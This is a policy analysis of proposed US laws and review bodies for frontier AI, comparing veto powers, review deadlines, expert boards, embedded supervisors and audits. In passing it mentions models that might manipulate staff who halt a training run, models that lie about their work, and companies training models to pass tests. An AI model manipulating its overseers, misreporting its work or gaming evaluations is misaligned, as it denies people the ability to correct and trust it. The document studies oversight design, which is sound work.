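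Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

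*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks in September between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text at that point.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require a binding review by the National Security Agency (NSA). Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical,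 biological or radiological weapons.

The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. However, MeriTalk reported that the company could go ahead by default if the government did not finish in time.

OpenAI proposed a weaker version in June 2026. Under its blueprint for a federal law, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a company could launch if CAISI was late. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a rule constrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

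The example from the theory of binding review shows how much this matters. There the developer passed 40 per cent of unsafe designs, and the reviewer passed 20 per cent of the ones it saw. If the reviewer misses the deadline for a share $x$ of the designs and the company releases those anyway, the share of unsafe designs that gets out is

$$0.40 \times \big(0.20\,(1-x) + x\big)$$

That figure is 8 per cent if every review is on time, 20.8 per cent if four in ten are late, and 24 per cent if half are late. An advisory reviewer whose objections the company heeds half the time also gives 24 per cent. The real result could be worse, because a dangerous model probably takes longer to review than a harmless one.

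Under approval by default, a company also gains by answering questions slowly or submitting several models at once. Reviewers who are running out of time may approve a model they would rather have tested further, as may have happened with the rushed drug approvals that Carpenter studied.

Companies have good reasons to want the deadline anyway. Without it, an agency whose approval they need could block a model by never answering, without giving a reason that a court could examine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies submit ten models every two months and the agency can review six. After a year, 24 models would either still be waiting or have been released without a completed review, depending on whether the law makes unreviewed models wait.

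The default also determines what a government can achieve by neglecting the agency. If AI releases had needed a vote of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the President's failure to fill its empty seats would have stopped every new model, whereas approval by default would have let them all through. For severe risks, I expect a legislature to prefer blocked releases, because companies would press the government to fill the seats, while the public might not notice that nobody was reviewing the models.

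Several changes could soften either rule. The review period could start only when the company has submitted everything the reviewer needs. If the review is late, the company could be allowed a limited release to vetted customers, like the one OpenAI chose for Astra. Or the regulator could lose some of its fees when it is late, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now does.

More staff would help most. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government-run system might be faster to set up than an industry of private assessors.

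### What Anthropic has asked for

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should go through mandatory testing, as airliners do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026).

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, published by Politico on 16 October, was much weaker. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

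Anthropic's draft used much the same test as the FRONTIER Act, but the model would stay available until the government had won in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model immediately and defend the order later. Requiring a judge's approval first helps protect against officials who demand the impossible, as they did of Anthropic in June. But the test is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison to airliners, because an aviation regulator can refuse to certify a plane when the manufacturer hasn't finished the tests, without proving that the plane is about to crash.

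Amodei published a fuller outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main elements:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
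- A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period is unusual because it would apply even if no one had found a fault. It would give reviewers time to look for problems, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they had nine days to test GPT-4o. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of most research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

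Amodei described the list as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws. This clearly departs from the leaked draft, but an outline omits most of the details that determine a veto's strength, such as the standard of proof and what happens if the testers are late.

### Capture, self-policing and proposals for a ban

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules only they can afford, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar argument in comments published by Freedom Bunker. He added that Amodei had worried about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

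The first complaint is partly right, since a licensing system favours companies with many lawyers. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because a start-up would not have to hire a licensed verifier until it had billions of dollars in revenue and had spent $10 billion on AI. Le Pogam's second complaint is stronger, because the events of June showed that officials can misuse a power to stop a model. The remedies are published standards, written reasons and a court that can act quickly. The FRONTIER Act partly provides the first two, but a company could not reach a court quickly under it.

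Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If they are right, a reviewer who approves models one at a time may approve each small step towards something that nobody should build. The SAFE AI draft's power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closest to dealing with this.

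The White House has preferred to let companies police themselves. In a March framework, it told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The June executive order on model testing ruled out mandatory licensing. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported, Trump dismissed executives' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". He describes the voluntary White House Accord as "morally binding". Schiff replied that companies face too much pressure from profits and competition for such promises to last, MeriTalk reported.

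In practice, however, the administration hasn't left companies to police themselves. It pulled Anthropic's models in June and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Companies may therefore have to choose between approval under published rules and under undisclosed ones.

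Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but if every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

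### Who makes the finding and who makes the decision

The EU AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act all allow technical experts outside the deciding agency to report on a model before public officials make a decision. The FRONTIER Act separates technical review from decision-making less clearly, because it would require verifiers to weigh benefits. But it would also require companies to publish the verifiers' reports, with redactions, within 30 days, so outsiders might find out if a verifier warned of danger and the Secretary did nothing.

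The American AI Security Act would have the NSA both test a model and make recommendations the company had to follow. An intelligence agency is likely to keep much of its reasoning secret, so outsiders might not know whether a recommendation came from a failed test or a policy preference. The SAFE AI draft keeps the evaluators and the Secretary in the same department. This could work well, because the evaluators would know what decision the Secretary faced. But the department's managers could also overrule the evaluators, as Federal Aviation Administration managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX. Congress could require evaluators to publish their findings, which would keep the findings distinct from the policy decision within one agency, as the National Research Council advised for chemicals.

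In the table, "ordinary court review" means the usual right to challenge a federal agency's final decision, which applies unless Congress limits it.

| Text | Who reviews | Standard | When | Who can stop the model | If the review is late | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The company; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Mainly the company's published framework | Regular reports and after incidents | A court, if a state persuades it | Release goes ahead | Higher court |
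| EU AI Act | European Commission, with advice from a scientific panel | Compliance with the Act and systemic risk | Mainly after release | European Commission | Model stays available | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for an order, imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or release | Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead | Hearing run by the Secretary, then federal court |
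| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Set through the new regulator's evaluations | Before release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Release waits, unless the law makes an exception | Ordinary court review |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Before internal use and release | Commerce Secretary | Release probably waits, since models must meet the standards | Ordinary court review; sponsors promise due process |
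| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Before release or after a substantial change | National Security Agency, through its recommendations | Company may release after 30 days, or 60 if extended | Ordinary court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | After the incident | Department of Homeland Security | Model keeps running | Ordinary court review |
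| Leaked Anthropic draft | Evaluators without a licence | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the government goes to court | A court | Release goes ahead | Higher court |

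## Proposed expert boards and supervisors for frontier AI

A law can give an agency the power to block a model without settling who examines it, who pays them and how good the evidence has to be. Several researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed bodies to review models. Some of these bodies could stop a model themselves. Others would leave that decision to officials, or rely on customers and insurers to avoid a company that ignores a bad report. Most of the designs are untried, so the best available test is whether they would have helped in the cases from spaceflight, nuclear power and AI companies.

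### Early ethics boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier concluded that a board's decisions could bind a company if the board was a separate legal entity and had a contract with the company. A committee of employees could hardly bind the company, because management could disband it. Even with a contract, the worst legal consequence for a company that defied the board would be liability for breach of contract. They thought binding boards would probably reduce risk more than advisory ones, but expected many companies to refuse to create them.

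The boards that existed had a poor record. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and these were about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A wrong decision about a post does Meta very little harm, so this power was much easier to give away than a veto over a model would be.

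Schuett and colleagues also described a rule that would let a company's directors overrule its ethics board only by a majority as large as the ethics board's. If the ethics board voted four to one against a launch, four-fifths of the directors would have to vote for it. Directors could then overrule a divided ethics board more easily than a united one, which makes sense because a narrow vote is weaker evidence that a launch is a mistake.

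### A board for a government-run project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a much more powerful board in 2025, for a project that does not exist. The proposal imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts and give it legal authority over the project. The project would need the board's approval at four checkpoints:

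- before pretraining starts
- after pretraining, before post-training begins
- before staff use the model internally
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. If the team could not make its case, the project would stop, even if only because nobody yet knew how to show that such a model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to happen, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a sound safety case for them.

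The burden of proof would therefore be on the developers, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail. Review would also start before the government had spent money on training, which would avoid the problem with Fermi 1's construction permit. But none of the checkpoints covers public release, so an AI company that copied the scheme would have to add one.

The proposal doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, although it matters a lot. Suppose the board has five members, each of whom passes 90 per cent of safe designs and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, like the single reviewer in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, requiring three votes approves 99 per cent of safe designs and 5.8 per cent of unsafe ones. Requiring four lowers these figures to 92 per cent and 0.7 per cent. If 2 per cent of designs are unsafe, requiring the fourth vote is worthwhile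 only if approving an unsafe design is at least 70 times as bad as blocking a safe one. In practice, requiring it would change fewer outcomes, because members who read the same safety case would often make the same mistakes.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the President nominate board members and the Senate confirm them, much as they do for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Since an empty board would stop the project, the President would have a strong reason to fill the seats, but also a reason to choose people who would approve the project.

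It would also be hard to agree on who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing board members by their general publication record, citing a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. But in the same survey, familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how experts perceived the risk, so whoever defines expertise for the board will also influence how strict it is.

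### The line between safety and strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible. It could halt a model but could not decide how to use one against an adversary or whether to negotiate with that adversary after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy. Members who feared losing a race might accept more risk without noticing. If the government wanted to use a model for forecasting, the board could test how often the model made things up, but not how adversaries would react to its forecasts.

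The board would make a larger value judgement in setting the acceptable level of risk. American reactor designers, for example, have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Congress could choose the equivalent figure for AI and leave the board to judge whether a safety case meets it. Any such figure would be hard to apply for now, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

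### Stopping a training run in an emergency

Under the same proposal, any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. One senior colleague, chosen by rota, would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. The employee who called the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board a few hours later. The President could also order a halt, but the board would have the final say on resuming.

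This would have helped at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when staff saw an alert but were unsure whether they should stop the run. It would have helped less in May, when engineers did not yet understand the strange network traffic.

An employee could sabotage the project by abusing the power to pause it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore describes a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, and others would have to review the request quickly. Letting staff pause training themselves seems better, since a false alarm would delay a weeks- or months-long training run by about an hour.

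### A supervisor inside each company

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to start with existing companies, without waiting for a law. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers and how they make decisions. Later, a contract would give outsiders the power to stop a model, and legislation would eventually make the arrangement last.

Each important decision would have a named owner. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The challenger's pay and promotion would not be allowed to depend on the decision going ahead. The public would see a summary that left out the challenger's name but named anyone who had overridden a warning. NASA's launch officials could have learned of the Thiokol engineers' objections from such a record.

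The contract would place a team of supervisors inside each company, funded from a shared pool and given the same access as employees. They would take a concern to a named senior employee, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the concern was still unresolved, a person who did not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short published list, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability.

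Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the contract would still have to specify what evidence justifies a stop, how long a stop lasts and how a company can appeal. They suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act. The stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had joined, to avoid penalising the first to sign.

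In the paper's outline, the independent body's five to seven members judge whether companies have properly answered questions about who holds control. They don't examine models or certify safety, and they have no power to stop anything, yet they would decide whether to extend an emergency stop. Without technical staff of its own, the body would have to take the supervisor's word over the company's.

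A company could also leave the contract when a stop became expensive. As a remedy, the paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insist on supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a stronger remedy, in which governments would let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. Belfield also expected that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. Belfield acknowledged that this approach would work only while frontier models need huge numbers of scarce chips.

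Rosenbacke and colleagues support their design with fifty older mechanisms, including referees, outside auditors and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They rightly call these illustrations rather than evidence, because they chose the examples to fit the principles, and the list therefore can't show how often such checks fail.

### Time to build and time to check

The same paper proposes that companies publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first, time to build, is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review whose contents the team decided in advance.

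If a company finishes a new model every six weeks and the only review team needs ten weeks for each, then after 60 weeks the company has built ten models and the team has had time to review at most six. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that accumulate in this way "review debt". Under the proposed supervision, a company would announce beforehand which checks it had to finish before the next step, and the supervisor would verify that it had finished them.

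They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, or that a long review is a good one. They also expect companies to manipulate the figures, for example by starting to count building time late. The figures would still be useful as a warning. If OpenAI had published how long it took to check GPT-4o, outsiders could have asked what its staff managed to test in nine days.

### An industry-funded standards body

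In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the US government oversees. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The body would write tests for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack and deception, and update them perhaps every quarter. It would eventually keep some tests secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

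Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, which he hoped to have running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, companies would voluntarily share a model with it for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the watchdog to be able to coordinate a slowdown among companies. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the proposal within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

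Starting voluntarily would let the testers find out whether their tests work before a failed test could keep a model off the market. But the design has serious gaps. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could still give the testers only nine. The body would review models only before release, so it would miss research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hassabis doesn't explain how a company could appeal, or who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory. TechCentral pointed out that he also doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

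Critics worry most about the funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the way banks and other issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

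Separating the money in this way makes sense, because a company that helps pay for the definition of "safe" influences how much risk the public must accept. Nguyen and colleagues also think the science is too immature for a reliable pass mark. They would certify a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of a model at a single point in time, and would tell the public that early results were provisional. This approach is more honest, but a company with excellent processes can still make a dangerous model, so someone would also have to decide about the model itself.

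### A government centre or private verifiers

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that review before release should be compulsory. It compares two possible reviewers, CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing office) and a group of private verifiers licensed by the government, like those in the FRONTIER Act.

CAISI could use classified information more easily, and everyone would know who was responsible for a decision. But government agencies can be slow, and a President could use the centre to punish a company for political reasons. Private verifiers might be quicker and harder for the White House to control, but they would have more trouble getting classified information. If the companies they audit pay them, they may approve models without real scrutiny.

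In overseeing Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration relied on the company's employees, and the agency's managers overruled its own specialists. For frontier AI, the government could reduce the first problem by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a levy. It could reduce the second by publishing the specialists' findings before anyone senior could change them.

Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act because it would not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Sexton would accept either kind of reviewer if a model that failed review could not go on sale. Decisions to block would be temporary and reversible where possible, and people who defend critical infrastructure would get new models first.

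Either choice requires more funding for CAISI. Its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Year-round audits of six companies would cost $24 million, assuming $4 million per company, which is in line with the rough prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Auditing without a veto

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a system that relies on people who need to trust a model but can't check it themselves. Auditors would see confidential information, test a company's claims and compare its practices with the law, industry practice and its own policies. Customers could then choose audited models, governments could require audits when they buy AI, and insurers could set premiums more accurately, all without auditors needing a veto.

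There is some evidence that outside testing works without one. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before launches, and the developers fixed them. Under the proposal, an "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Audit reports would list the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

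*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. This objection is stronger when the people harmed are not the developer's customers. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that lies about its work, so a bad audit could cost the developer sales. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may still work well for the bank, and most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. Insurance could make the developer pay for such risks in advance, but some insurers exclude harm from AI.

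*Frontier AI Auditing* also presents audits as a complement to regulation. A legislature could therefore use the auditors' findings but give someone else the power to stop a model.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Access | Standard of evidence | Appeal | Emergency stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | President and Senate | Government | Same as on-site contractors | Safety case that meets the board's risk limit | Board has the final say on resuming a run | Any technical employee, or the President |
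| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Not settled, but the company can't dismiss the person who can stop a model | Pooled fund | Same as employees | Left to the contract | Fast appeal, with details left to the contract | Short stop that the independent body can extend |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled | Mostly AI companies | Models up to 30 days before release | Pass mark on the body's tests | None described | Body could coordinate a slowdown |
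| CAISI, as Sexton describes it | Government | Congress | Easier access to classified information | Whether the model is safe to release | None described, but blocks would be temporary | None described |
| Private verifiers, as Sexton describes them | Government licenses them; companies hire them | Companies | Harder access to classified information | Whether the company's safety claims and procedures hold up | None described | Commerce Secretary, after a warning |
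| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Companies, from accredited auditors | Companies at lower levels; others at the top two | Increases over four levels | Company claims, law and industry practice | Company can correct factual errors | Left to the company or a regulator |

### A week before launch

Suppose the reviewer notices a week before launch that nobody has tested the model with its refusals removed. The tests would take three weeks, so waiting for them would delay the launch by two.

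Under the design by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the supervisor can still stop the launch on Sunday if the senior employee, the company's board and the independent body all refuse to delay it. This assumes that enough companies have signed the contract, that the model is capable enough for its release to be on the list, and that the contract gives the senior employee one day to respond and the board and the independent body two days each.

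Whether the stop survives an appeal depends on what evidence the contract requires. If the supervisor can stop a launch because a required test is missing, the appeal panel only has to check whether anyone ran the test, which it could do in an afternoon. If the contract requires evidence of danger, the supervisor has none, and the model launches on schedule.

Suppose instead that the company has only an auditor, who makes the same discovery on the same day. The finding is true, so the company can't correct it. The auditor sends the full report to the company's executives and board and prepares a summary for the public. The chief executive can still launch on Tuesday. A government department that requires a clean audit might refuse to buy the model, but other customers could start using it immediately.

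The tests finish two weeks after the launch. If they show that the model gives dangerous help, the company can shut it down on its own servers but can't take back help the model has already given.
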